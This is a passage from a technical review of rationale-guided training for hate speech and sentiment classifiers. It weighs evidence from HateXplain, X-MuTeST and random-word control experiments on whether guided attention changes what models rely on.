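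In the second, a friendly post contains a reclaimed slur. The guided head put 0.99 of its attention on the slur, and the model correctly labelled the post as inoffensive. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that guidance may help the model to distinguish attacks from use within the group. The highlight doesn't show this distinction, because a moderator would also expect to see a slur in the strongest colour on a hateful post. The explanation loss was switched off for normal posts, so it only trained the head to look for words that annotators mark in toxic ones.

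The paper also argues that errors in the dataset make the model look worse than it is. The model mislabelled 597 of the 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them to be problematic. Without those 335, accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. But the researchers reviewed only posts the model had got wrong, so removing any of them was bound to raise its accuracy. Some of the labels the model matched were presumably doubtful too.

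Kim and colleagues' masked rationale prediction teaches a model to recognise the marked words without guiding its attention. In the same table, the model's attention has a Token-F1 of 0.504 and a comprehensiveness of 0.479, only slightly higher than plain BERT's. Learning to predict the marks seems to have had little effect on which words the model attended to.

### Four guided attributions

Qureshi and colleagues compared four attribution methods inside the explanation loss. They used RoBERTa for HateXplain and its multilingual version, XLM-R, for BullySent, a set of about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. They merged hateful and offensive posts into one class and applied the explanation loss, a KL divergence from the human marks, only to posts in that class.

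They highlighted either a fixed number of words or every word scoring above a threshold. The table gives the results for a fixed number of words. "Drop" is their name for comprehensiveness.

| Guided attribution | HateXplain F1 | Token-F1 | Drop | BullySent F1 | Token-F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
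| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The main problem is that Qureshi and colleagues did not explain the model trained without an explanation loss, so the first row of the table has dashes and there is no baseline for comparison. Attention may match the human marks best on HateXplain because training moved it there, or because RoBERTa's attention was already fairly close. Qureshi and colleagues say in the abstract that guiding gradients and attention improves plausibility and faithfulness, but the table cannot show an improvement in either.

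The drops are also hard to compare because the table does not list the highlight length or threshold used for each result. The paper tests highlights of 3 to 25 words, and the average HateXplain post has fewer than 25 words. Switching from a fixed number of words to a threshold cuts the drop for gradient times input on HateXplain from 0.63 to 0.35 and doubles the drop for integrated gradients on BullySent from 0.41 to 0.82.

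On HateXplain, the model trained with LIME reached the same F1 as the one trained with attention, although its explanations overlapped very little with the human rationales. The small gain in F1 therefore does not seem to depend on how well the guided attribution matches the rationales. The low overlap is also odd, because training was supposed to push LIME's attributions towards the rationales. Standard LIME software returns plain numbers with no gradient to the model's parameters, so the LIME loss would have had no effect unless the team worked around this.

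Qureshi and colleagues also measured how similarly the methods rank the words. Kendall's tau was about 0.45 between attention and gradient times input, lower between either of them and integrated gradients, and close to zero or negative between LIME and the others. The methods therefore still ranked the words differently after training towards the same human marks. The best λ was 5 for HateXplain and 0.05 for BullySent. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a strong explanation loss is harmful on BullySent because its posts are noisier.

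A later preprint, *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), reports the same scores to two decimals in every cell, so it does not add independent evidence. It describes the experiment differently, with a squared error in place of the KL divergence and about 10,000 posts in BullySent. It also states that BullySent has no human rationales, whereas Qureshi and colleagues say that it does. Token-F1 cannot be computed without human rationales, so the preprint's description of BullySent conflicts with its own table. Until this is cleared up, the HateXplain results are safer to use.

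The preprint also reports running speeds on HateXplain. The plain model completed 13.3 steps per second when labelling posts. Adding an explanation reduced this to 7.0 with attention, 3.9 with gradient times input, 1.0 with integrated gradients and 0.85 with LIME. The slowdown would be noticeable for a platform that wants a highlight on every flagged post.

### Before and after in three languages

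In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) provide the before-and-after comparison that the other studies lack. They collected rationales for 6,004 Hindi and 6,334 English posts from Twitter and 4,492 Telugu comments from YouTube, each labelled hateful or not hateful. They trained XLM-R and MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages, with and without the rationales, and explained all the models with the same two post-hoc methods.

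The guided attribution is computed from the model's final vectors rather than taken from its own attention weights. It is the dot product of each token's final vector with the classification token's final vector, turned into shares with softmax. Training weights the explanation loss at 0.3 and the classification loss at 0.7. Because the model predicts the label from the same classification vector, the explanation loss acts closer to the decision than a loss on one attention head several layers below.

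The table shows the results for LIME, which is non-guided, before and after training with rationales.

| Language and encoder | Accuracy | Token-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, XLM-R | 0.793 → 0.846 | 0.514 → 0.549 | 0.647 → 0.740 | 0.309 → 0.138 |
| Telugu, MuRIL | 0.860 → 0.874 | 0.552 → 0.561 | 0.668 → 0.697 | 0.129 → 0.080 |
| Hindi, XLM-R | 0.854 → 0.859 | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.665 → 0.701 | 0.730 → 0.531 |
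| Hindi, MuRIL | 0.827 → 0.836 | 0.312 → 0.316 | 0.559 → 0.689 | 0.552 → 0.494 |
| English, XLM-R | 0.822 → 0.835 | 0.389 → 0.467 | 0.650 → 0.745 | 0.124 → 0.056 |
| English, MuRIL | 0.831 → 0.843 | 0.391 → 0.455 | 0.737 → 0.799 | 0.090 → 0.086 |

Every score improved with the first explanation method. With the second, comprehensiveness and sufficiency also improved in all six cases, and Token-F1 improved in five. Across both methods, comprehensiveness rose by 0.07 on average.

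The English results are the best evidence in these studies that rationale training can change what a model relies on. LIME uses only the model's probabilities, and after training the words it selected overlapped more with the annotators' marks and had more influence on the prediction. In Hindi, however, MuRIL's comprehensiveness rose by 0.13 but its Token-F1 rose by only 0.004, so the model became more dependent on a few words, but those words did not match the annotators' marks noticeably better.

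These results support only limited conclusions. Rehman and colleagues do not report how much the results vary over repeated runs, and the twelve improvements are not independent because they come from applying two explanation methods to the same six pairs of models. The models trained on rationales were also more accurate and may have been more confident, in which case their predicted probabilities had further to fall when words were removed. The comparison also lacks a control model trained on randomly chosen words, which researchers have used on other tasks.

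The highlight length is a particular problem for Telugu. Rehman and colleagues mask the top five tokens to measure comprehensiveness, but the average Telugu comment has only 6.5 words, of which annotators marked about three. Masking five of six words would lower most models' confidence, whatever the explanation. The Hindi sufficiency figures are also strange. Keeping only the top five tokens lowers the probability by 0.49 to 0.73, yet in three of the four cases removing those tokens lowers it even further. The models may depend on the context, or they may handle posts that consist mostly of mask tokens poorly.

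The second explanation method, their own, compares the model's output for the whole post with its output for single words, pairs and triples, and averages the differences for all the phrases that contain a given word. As printed, the formula gives higher scores to less important words. If the full example post has a probability of 0.90, "vermin" alone 0.80 and "and" alone 0.05, the differences are 0.10 and 0.85, so "and" would look far more important. The method's high comprehensiveness suggests that the software instead deletes each phrase and runs the model on the rest.

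The complete X-MuTeST system has a second training stage that replaces the human marks with the model's own top words under this method as the target. It then adds words picked out by Llama 3.1, a large language model from 2024. This gives the highest Token-F1 in all three languages (0.623 in Telugu, 0.434 in Hindi and 0.513 in English), but some of the highlighted words come from a model that had no part in the classifier's decision. Combining the two lists also makes the highlight longer, unless it is cut to five words, and deleting a longer highlight usually lowers the probability more.

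Llama's own results in Hindi show that a model can match human marks well and still label posts poorly. The words it chose had a Token-F1 of 0.426, almost as high as the complete system's, but only 52 percent of its labels were correct. Labeling every post harmless would have been correct for about 66 percent of the dataset. A newer language model would probably do better on the labels.

On HateXplain, the complete system scored 0.314 on IoU-F1 and 0.587 on Token-F1. Both scores are higher than any in the 2021 table and lower than those of Eilertsen and colleagues. At least two of the three studies used different highlight rules, so this ranking should not carry much weight.

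### Disagreement over the target

All these scores treat the human rationale as the correct answer, but annotators often disagree about it. In HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues found even less agreement on the labels (0.42, where Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46) than on the rationales (0.49). On average, two annotators' marks on the same post overlap with an IoU of only 0.35, which corresponds to a Token-F1 of about 0.52. A typical annotator would therefore fail the IoU test if scored against another annotator. The guided head's Token-F1 of 0.651 can be higher because its target is a compromise between annotators.

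Rehman and colleagues reduced disagreement among their annotators by giving them more guidance after the first round and having them mark the posts again. Agreement was moderate to substantial in the first round, and overall agreement rose to between 0.81 and 0.85 in the second. The new annotations are a more consistent target, but some of the agreement comes from the guidance.

In one HateXplain post, the writer calls people who support illegal immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives and globalists". Two annotators labelled the post hateful, and the third labelled it offensive. The third annotator marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees", which the other two did not, but left out "illegal", which they both marked. The majority rationale has six words, and the union of all three annotators' rationales has nine. A model that highlights exactly the six majority words would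 have a Token-F1 of 1.00 against the majority rationale and 0.80 against the union. Eilertsen and colleagues scored their model against majority rationales, while Qureshi and colleagues used the union.

Muscato and colleagues trained the single-head method on several versions of the target. With "soft" targets, each word's target is the share of annotators who marked it, and the model also trains on the share who chose each label. The first four columns of numbers are for HateXplain and the last two are for the Portuguese data.

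| Target | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | Comprehensiveness | IoU-F1, Portuguese | Token-F1, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.716 | 0.745 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.428 | 0.321 | 0.556 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.535 |
| Soft | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.655 |

The random target has the highest IoU-F1 on HateXplain. The paper says only that the tokens are "randomly sampled", without saying from what or how many. Most likely they were sampled from words that annotators had marked. They are unlikely to come from the whole post, because highlighting five or six random words in an average post would give a Token-F1 of about 0.24, and no model can learn to predict a purely random choice. A score of 0.635 would then be very hard to explain. If the tokens did come from marked words, the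 result is evidence about incomplete human rationales rather than meaningless ones.

The measure itself is uncertain too. The paper's appendix defines IoU-F1 for a post as

IoU-F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

This formula is equivalent to Token-F1. For example, if a highlight of four words and a rationale of five share three, the IoU is 3/6 = 0.50 and the formula gives 0.67, the same as the usual calculation from precision (0.75) and recall (0.60). If the software had used this formula, the two columns would be identical. They differ, so it must have used another formula, probably the one with the 0.5 threshold that the main text describes.

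The majority row is also hard to compare with the others, because its figures are identical to the averages over five runs that Eilertsen and colleagues had published, while the other rows come from new training with one random seed. This seems to matter a great deal in Portuguese. Only two experts annotated each comment, so any word that either marked has the support of half the annotators. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a rule that keeps such words, which makes the majority and the union the same target. Yet the IoU-F1 is 0.716 for one and 0.321 for the other. If they did use that rule, the gap comes from differences between the two studies' software or settings, and the same differences could easily account for the much smaller gaps in English.

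Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally score better on the measures. The evidence is strongest for the labels, where soft targets brought the model's probabilities closer to the split among annotators, with a divergence of 0.120 instead of 0.180 on HateXplain (lower is better). For the explanations, soft targets gave the best Token-F1 in English but not in Portuguese, and comprehensiveness was slightly lower than for the majority target in both languages. Muscato and colleagues are more careful in the abstract of the version for an October 2026 conference, where they write that softer targets better capture the variation between annotators and that the measures reveal complementary aspects of an explanation.

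Training on soft targets can change the class a model predicts, not just its confidence. For the post about liberals and globalists, the model trained on majority labels and rationales highlighted exactly the six words in the majority rationale and predicted hateful. The soft model highlighted all nine words and gave offensive a probability of 0.7 and hateful 0.3, almost the reverse of the annotators' two-to-one vote for hateful.

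Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate the soft model's highlights on 40 posts. The raters often disagreed, especially when the hostility was implicit. For a post saying that girls who join the Boy Scouts had better bring the boys sandwiches "like real women", plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The raters also judged whether the highlights reflected what had influenced the model. For a post that calls a moderate Muslim a "worthless dog" for not opposing extremists, four of the five gave the highest score. But they saw only the post, the highlights and the predicted label, so they could not know what had influenced the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

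## Does rationale training change what the model relies on?

The usual argument for training on rationales has three premises. The first is that the explanation loss makes the guided attribution match the words people marked. The second is that the model therefore relies more on those words when it chooses a label. The third is that the marked words are real reasons, so a model that relies on them does better on texts from new sources. The hate speech comparisons mostly tested whether the guided attribution changed. Studies of sentiment classifiers have tested the rest of the argument more directly, by explaining the trained model with non-guided methods and by replacing the human rationales with random words.

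### Better accuracy on unfamiliar reviews

Joshi and colleagues reported some of the most encouraging results. They trained BigBird, a relative of RoBERTa that can read long texts, on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset). They tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. In the last row, general lists of sentiment words replaced the annotators' marks.

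| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Guided attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Guided gradient times input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Guided gradient times input, word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Accuracy hardly changed on SST but rose on all three new sources, by up to 6.4 points. Guided attention also helped with reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. The share of reviews for which the model correctly classified both the original and every edited version rose from 73.9 to 81.3 percent. Guided gradient times input raised the F1 score from 46.2 to as much as 55.3 on sentence pairs from an unseen dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

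Models trained with the word lists did about as well on new reviews as models trained with the annotators' marks. This fits the argument, because a list of sentiment words is also a list of plausible reasons, but it means these gains did not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular sentence. On short artificial sentences that test skills such as handling typos and negation, the models trained with word lists did worse than those trained with annotators' marks, and most of them failed more often than the ordinary model.

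Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model learned which words matter. When Joshi and colleagues used rationales for a random 5 percent of the training sentences, accuracy on full film reviews was 92.4 percent. It fell to 86.2 percent with rationales for 15 percent of the sentences, and was 89.8 percent with rationales for half. If the gains came from relying on the marked words, accuracy should have risen as more sentences had rationales.

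Joshi and colleagues also compared the value of annotators' time, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences. Half an hour of marking words, enough for about 16 rationales, helped roughly as much as 24 hours of labelling, enough for about 615 new sentences. They suggest that labels from new annotators at first made the training data less consistent. Even so, 16 rationales can contain very little information about which words express sentiment in general.

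Three training runs are also few when results vary this much. The ordinary model's accuracy on full film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so one bad run could account for much of the gap.

### Guided attention moves, other attributions stay

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and distance (absolute error), but with 15 runs for each setting. They compared six attributions with the human rationales using AUC, the chance that a random marked word scores higher than a random unmarked one. Random scores would get 50 percent. Two of the columns are for DecompX, with and without the classification head (the model's final layer). ALTI is similar to rollout but also takes the value vectors into account. The runs in the last three rows use a limit on the explanation loss instead of a fixed λ.

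| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX without head | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Guided attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Guided rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Guided gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
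| Guided attention, with limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Guided rollout, with limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Guided gradient times input, with limit | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Guiding attention raised the agreement between the attention weights and the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement stayed about the same for DecompX with the classification head (58.5 before and 58.4 after), rollout, and gradient times input. A moderator who saw only the attention weights would conclude that the model had learned to use the right words, but the other three methods don't support that conclusion.

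An unchanged average could hide changes on individual sentences, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared the word rankings directly. Two ordinary models trained from different random seeds never rank the words identically, so the difference between them gives a baseline for chance variation. For every method except attention, the rankings from a guided model and an ordinary one were about as similar as those from two ordinary models.

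ALTI is a partial exception, since its agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. But its calculation includes the top-layer attention, so some of this rise may come directly from the guided weights. Models trained on the explanation loss alone, with no labels, support this reading. When attention was guided, ALTI's agreement rose to 78.2 even though the model had learned nothing about sentiment, while DecompX with the head fell to 52.0. An attribution outside the loss is therefore a better check if it shares little of its calculation with the guided one.

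DecompX might be missing a real change, since no attribution perfectly records a model's reasoning. But when Ferreira and colleagues ran deletion tests on the ordinary model, DecompX and ALTI were the most faithful of the six attribution methods.

### How lower layers keep using other words

A model can achieve a low loss on top-layer attention while still relying on the same words as before, because the lower layers have already mixed information from different words into the vectors that the top layer receives.

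Suppose a two-layer classifier relies on "they" in the post "they are vermin and should leave", and training has moved 0.9 of the classification token's top-layer attention to "vermin". The remaining 0.1 stays on the classification token itself. In the layer below, both "vermin" and the classification token put 0.8 of their attention on "they" and 0.2 on themselves. Rollout averages each of these weights with the residual connection and multiplies along the paths:

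"they" = 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.40
"vermin" = 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27

The classification token's own starting vector accounts for the remaining 0.33. The attention weights would highlight "vermin", but by this estimate more of the information comes from "they". Some of that information arrives through the vector at "vermin", and the rest was already in the classification token's vector and passes through the residual connection without any top-layer attention to "they".

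Ferreira and colleagues computed attributions at each layer and found that guided attention raised agreement with the rationales only at the top layer. They describe the model as "hacking" the loss, meaning that it lowers the penalty without making the change the penalty was supposed to produce. This requires no hidden strategy in the model, because training follows the easiest way to reduce the loss, and changing the top layer's weights is easier than changing how the model uses words.

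A loss on rollout makes this harder. The rollout score at each layer depends directly on the score at the layer below, so the loss also penalises attention to unmarked words in lower layers. In the example, it would penalise the 0.40 for "they".

### Forcing the model to match

In ordinary joint training, guiding rollout barely changed rollout itself (27.9 to 28.7). The model could have matched the rationales much better, since training on the explanation loss alone reduced that loss to 0.032, compared with 0.064 in joint training. Ferreira and colleagues chose the weight λ by how well the model learned the labels, and at that weight most of the explanation loss remained. Raising λ as far as 100 brought the explanation loss down to its minimum but increased the classification loss.

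They therefore used the strict limit on the explanation loss, which the software enforces by adjusting the loss's weight during training, raising it as long as the loss is too high. When they applied this limit to rollout, agreement rose for every attribution, including those outside the loss. Agreement for DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the classification head and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it. By all these measures, the model relied much more on the marked words. Applying the same limit to attention had no such effect on DecompX.

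The F1 scores show what happened to the labels.

| Training | SST | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDB film reviews | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Guided attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Guided rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Guided attention, with limit | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Guided rollout, with limit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
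| Guided gradient times input, with limit | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The models that relied more on the marked words did worse on every dataset, including the one they were trained on. The models that did better on new data had hardly changed what they relied on. Guided rollout is the clearest example. It improved scores on new data almost as much as guided attention did, but none of the six attributions moved by more than about a point. Setting a limit to make attention match the rationales even more closely removed most of the benefit.

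The gains are also smaller than the earlier study suggested. On full film reviews, guided attention raised F1 by 2.1 points over 15 runs, whereas Joshi and colleagues reported a gain of 6.4 points in accuracy over three runs. Much of the 2.1-point gain arose because ordinary training more often produced a model that did poorly on new reviews. Guided attention reduced the standard deviation across runs from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

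Ferreira and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which runs would do well on new data. Neither the F1 score on SST nor agreement with human rationales predicted this, even when they measured agreement on the new reviews. A developer therefore cannot find the version that generalises best by choosing the one with the most plausible highlights.

All of this evidence comes from one model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not test any.

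### Random words as a control

If the content of the rationales does not explain the gains, the extra loss might help simply because it makes training harder. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by training BERT and DeBERTa to attend to random words. For each text, they picked as many words as the annotators had marked, from the unmarked words wherever possible. If marked words help because they are good reasons, random words should help less or do harm.

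The random words often helped just as much. The table gives BERT's F1 scores after training on full-length film reviews. The guided scores are averages over the five distances that Herrewijnen and colleagues tried.

| Attention target | 500 reviews, same source | 500 reviews, tested on Yelp | All 1,472 reviews, same source | All 1,472 reviews, tested on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
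| Human rationales | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

With 500 training reviews, human rationales and random words both brought large gains as training targets, and the human rationales did only about 2 points better. With all the reviews, neither target helped much.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that the explanation loss acts as noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that the model could reduce the classification loss only by memorising. Ordinary BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided models did not, and their training curves were similar with human rationales and with random words. In the main experiments, a loss that spreads attention evenly over the whole text did not help. This also fits the noise explanation,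 because an even target is the same for every text and so adds little randomness.

The small training sets may exaggerate the benefit of both targets. Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, and some ordinary models ended up barely trained. With 200 SST training sentences, for example, plain BERT had an F1 score of 0.37, close to what it would get by always choosing the same label. In such cases the explanation loss may mainly help by preventing a failed training run, as it did for Ferreira and colleagues.

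SHAP provides a check that does not depend on attention. On SST, one of the distances raised attention's agreement with the rationales from an AUC of 0.49 to 0.83, while SHAP's agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across the experiments, SHAP's agreement tracked how well the model classified texts rather than attention's agreement. Ferreira and colleagues found the same split with a very different kind of explanation method.

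### The results on HateXplain

Herrewijnen and colleagues report that HateXplain was the only dataset where guiding attention did not improve performance on new data, but their detailed results are a little more favourable. The table gives F1 scores, again averaged over the five distances, for BERT trained on all the HateXplain posts they used and tested on three other hate speech datasets.

| Attention target | Ethos | White supremacist forum | Dynahate |
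|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human rationales | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Random words | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Human rationales perform slightly better, but by no more than 2 points, and random words account for part of that. With only 500 training posts, guided models usually did worse than the plain one. However, the hyperparameter search gave some of them a learning rate about a thousand times smaller than the plain model's, so they hardly learned anything.

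The training data also make this a difficult test. Herrewijnen and colleagues kept only posts with human rationales, which excluded posts that annotators considered normal. The models learned to separate hateful posts from offensive ones, but the other datasets required them to separate hateful posts from harmless ones. A platform would not train its classifier this way, so these results are weak evidence about moderation in practice.

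DeBERTa's explanations showed a different pattern on HateXplain. After training on all the posts with one of the distances, SHAP's agreement with the human rationales rose from 0.57 to 0.75. With random words as the target, it rose to 0.74, so nearly all of the change occurred without any information about which words people had marked. Without this control, the rise would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned to rely on the marked words. Better classification does not explain the rise, because the model trained to spread its attention evenly had an equally good F1 score, but its SHAP agreement stayed at 0.57.

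### Planted punctuation

Human rationales did better than random words when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 film reviews. In the altered positive reviews, they changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks. In the altered negative ones, they changed full stops and exclamation marks to question marks. They then tested the models on reviews with the same pattern, the opposite pattern and ordinary punctuation. A model that relies on the punctuation should fail when the pattern is reversed.

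With a quarter of the reviews altered, ordinary DeBERTa had an F1 score of 0.51 on the reversed pattern. The table gives the scores for guided models.

| Distance in the explanation loss | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| KL divergence | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Attention on unmarked words | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Order loss | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Squared error | 0.55 | 0.55 |

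The most impressive comparison is with absolute error, 0.73 against 0.52. But each figure averages only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.34, so the gap could easily be chance. With order loss, random words did slightly better. The two squared-error results are identical on every measure in the detailed table, even attention's agreement with the rationales, which suggests a copying mistake.

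BERT provides firmer evidence. When three quarters of the reviews were altered, every version of BERT failed almost completely on the reversed pattern. But on reviews with ordinary punctuation, plain BERT scored 0.55, while models guided by human rationales averaged 0.77 and models guided by random words averaged 0.60. Human rationales were ahead with four of the five distances. The random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so neither kind of target directed attention to the shortcut. The advantage therefore seems to come from directing attention to words that express sentiment.

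Increasing λ made human rationales more effective against the shortcut. This agrees with Ross and colleagues' experiment on digits with a grey square, where a strong penalty removed a shortcut whose location they knew. Here the annotators did not know about the shortcut, but they marked words that the model could use instead.

### Changed behaviour, unchanged SHAP scores

On these altered reviews, the guided models behaved differently from the ordinary ones, but SHAP's agreement with the human rationales barely changed. For DeBERTa with absolute error, agreement was 0.58 with either kind of target and 0.57 with none. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the model's way of deciding may have changed only slightly, or that SHAP may be unable to detect the change.

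The choice of score could also explain the puzzle. It compares marked words with unmarked ones and does not report how much weight SHAP gives to punctuation. An average review has 33 marked tokens and 456 unmarked ones. Suppose that 20 of the unmarked tokens are planted punctuation marks, that SHAP at first ranks all 20 above every marked word, and that after training it ranks all 20 below. The model would have stopped using the shortcut entirely, but the AUC would rise by only

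20 / 456 = 0.04

A change of that size is easy to miss with SHAP explanations for only 100 reviews. Adding up the SHAP scores of the punctuation marks would be a much more sensitive test, as would editing the punctuation and measuring how much the predicted probability changes.

The attention weights are also puzzling. The best result, 0.73 on the reversed pattern, came from DeBERTa models whose attention agreed with the human rationales slightly less than ordinary models' attention did (0.59 against 0.63). In BERT, attention moved towards the rationales, as expected, which is another reason to put more weight on the BERT results.

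### Trading accuracy for plausibility

An explanation loss is not the only way to train on rationales. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, avoid guiding any attribution. Their model reads the human rationale as a text of its own, and also reads random selections of words from the same post. The loss is

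rationale loss = −ln [exp(z_human) / (exp(z_human) + Σ exp(z_random))]

where each z is the score for the correct label when the model sees only those words. Suppose "vermin" alone scores 3.0 for hateful and two random selections score 1.0 each. The loss is then 0.24. If all three had the same score, it would be 1.10. Training therefore rewards the model for finding the marked words better evidence for the label than other words.

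Resck and colleagues train 30 models, each with a different split of a total weight of 1 between this loss and the classification loss. They look for models that no other model beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. The table shows how the models they preferred for HateXplain differ from ordinary ones, using only hateful and normal posts. The highlights come from LIME, which is non-guided here.

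| Classifier | Accuracy, points | AUPRC, points | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.8 | +1.1 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.8 | +2.5 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | −9.4 | +7.0 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Rationale training makes the two small BERT models slightly less accurate and their explanations slightly more plausible. Logistic regression loses far more accuracy, over 9 points, for a 7-point gain in AUPRC. On a set of tweets labelled for sentiment, however, all three classifiers improved slightly in both accuracy and plausibility.

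These gains reflect real changes in the models' probabilities, but the evidence for greater reliance on the marked words is mixed. Part of the large improvement in sufficiency is expected, because this training gives the model practice at classifying fragments. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, so removing the highlighted words affected the predictions a little less than before. Resck and colleagues also chose their preferred models using the test results, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

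Most of these experiments trained only the classification head and left the encoder unchanged. This makes it quick to train dozens of models but limits how far each model can change. If the encoder has mixed the word "they" into the vector for the whole post, the head can give the resulting numbers less weight but cannot separate the word's contribution from the rest of the post.

They also compared their method with Mathew and colleagues' guided attention, using BERT and all three HateXplain labels. Guided attention had higher accuracy (67.5 against 66.5 percent) and comprehensiveness (0.53 against 0.40), while their method had a slightly higher AUPRC (73.0 against 72.0). The comparison used one selected model for each method, so it does not establish which is better.

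The trade-off may also depend on the rationales. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), cited by Joshi and colleagues, found in *What to Learn, and How* that human rationales differ in how much useful information they give a model, and that matching them as closely as possible does not always improve its predictions. For example, an annotator might mark only "vermin" as risky in "my uncle calls them vermin and he is wrong", and training the model to match that would teach it to ignore the words that make the post harmless. Ferreira and colleagues suggest letting the model learn which rationales to use, and which layers and attention heads to guide.

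### What defenders can reply

Resck and colleagues respond to the criticism that training for plausibility produces explanations that merely please people. They argue that because their training changes the model but not the explanation method, a more plausible highlight should reflect a real change in how the model decides. This is a good defence of methods that leave attributions out of the loss, but it does not apply to a method that guides attention and then shows users the same attention weights.

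Another reply is that the limit in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment was too strict. It pushed the model to give equal weight to every marked word and almost none to the others, although some unmarked words, such as "not", carry meaning. The loss of accuracy shows that this extreme is harmful, but a milder shift towards the marked words might still help. Joshi and colleagues likewise suggest that training with some distances gives poor results on new reviews because it leaves the model too little freedom in how it weights each marked word. However, nobody has yet shown how large a shift would help. With moderate weights, Ferreira and colleagues' models gained accuracy without relying more on the marked words.

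Defenders could also say that film reviews leave little room for improvement, because an ordinary classifier already relies on words such as "great". The results with planted punctuation support this argument, since human rationales helped most where the ordinary model had learned something wrong. Hate speech data contain real shortcuts of this kind, so rationales might help more there than on clean reviews. However, DecompX's agreement with the rationales was only 58.5 in the ordinary sentiment model, which suggests that the model had room to improve and that guided attention did not improve it.

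A developer who mainly wants a reliable classifier may not care why rationale training helps, since fewer failed training runs are useful either way, especially with a few hundred labelled texts. But if randomly chosen words prevent those failures as well as annotated rationales do, the developer can avoid paying for rationale annotation.

Rehman and colleagues' English results are still the best evidence that rationale training changes what hate speech classifiers rely on. But their experiments had no random-word control, and on HateXplain, training DeBERTa on random targets shifted its SHAP scores towards the words people had marked nearly as much as training on human rationales did.

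## Identity terms and unequal explanations

When a hate speech classifier relies on group names such as "Muslim" or "gay", members of those groups can have harmless posts about their own lives removed. Developers have used both post-hoc explanations and explanation-aware training to address this fault, often together. When they combine the two, they find the fault with a post-hoc method, then add the same attribution to the training loss.

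### A penalty on group names

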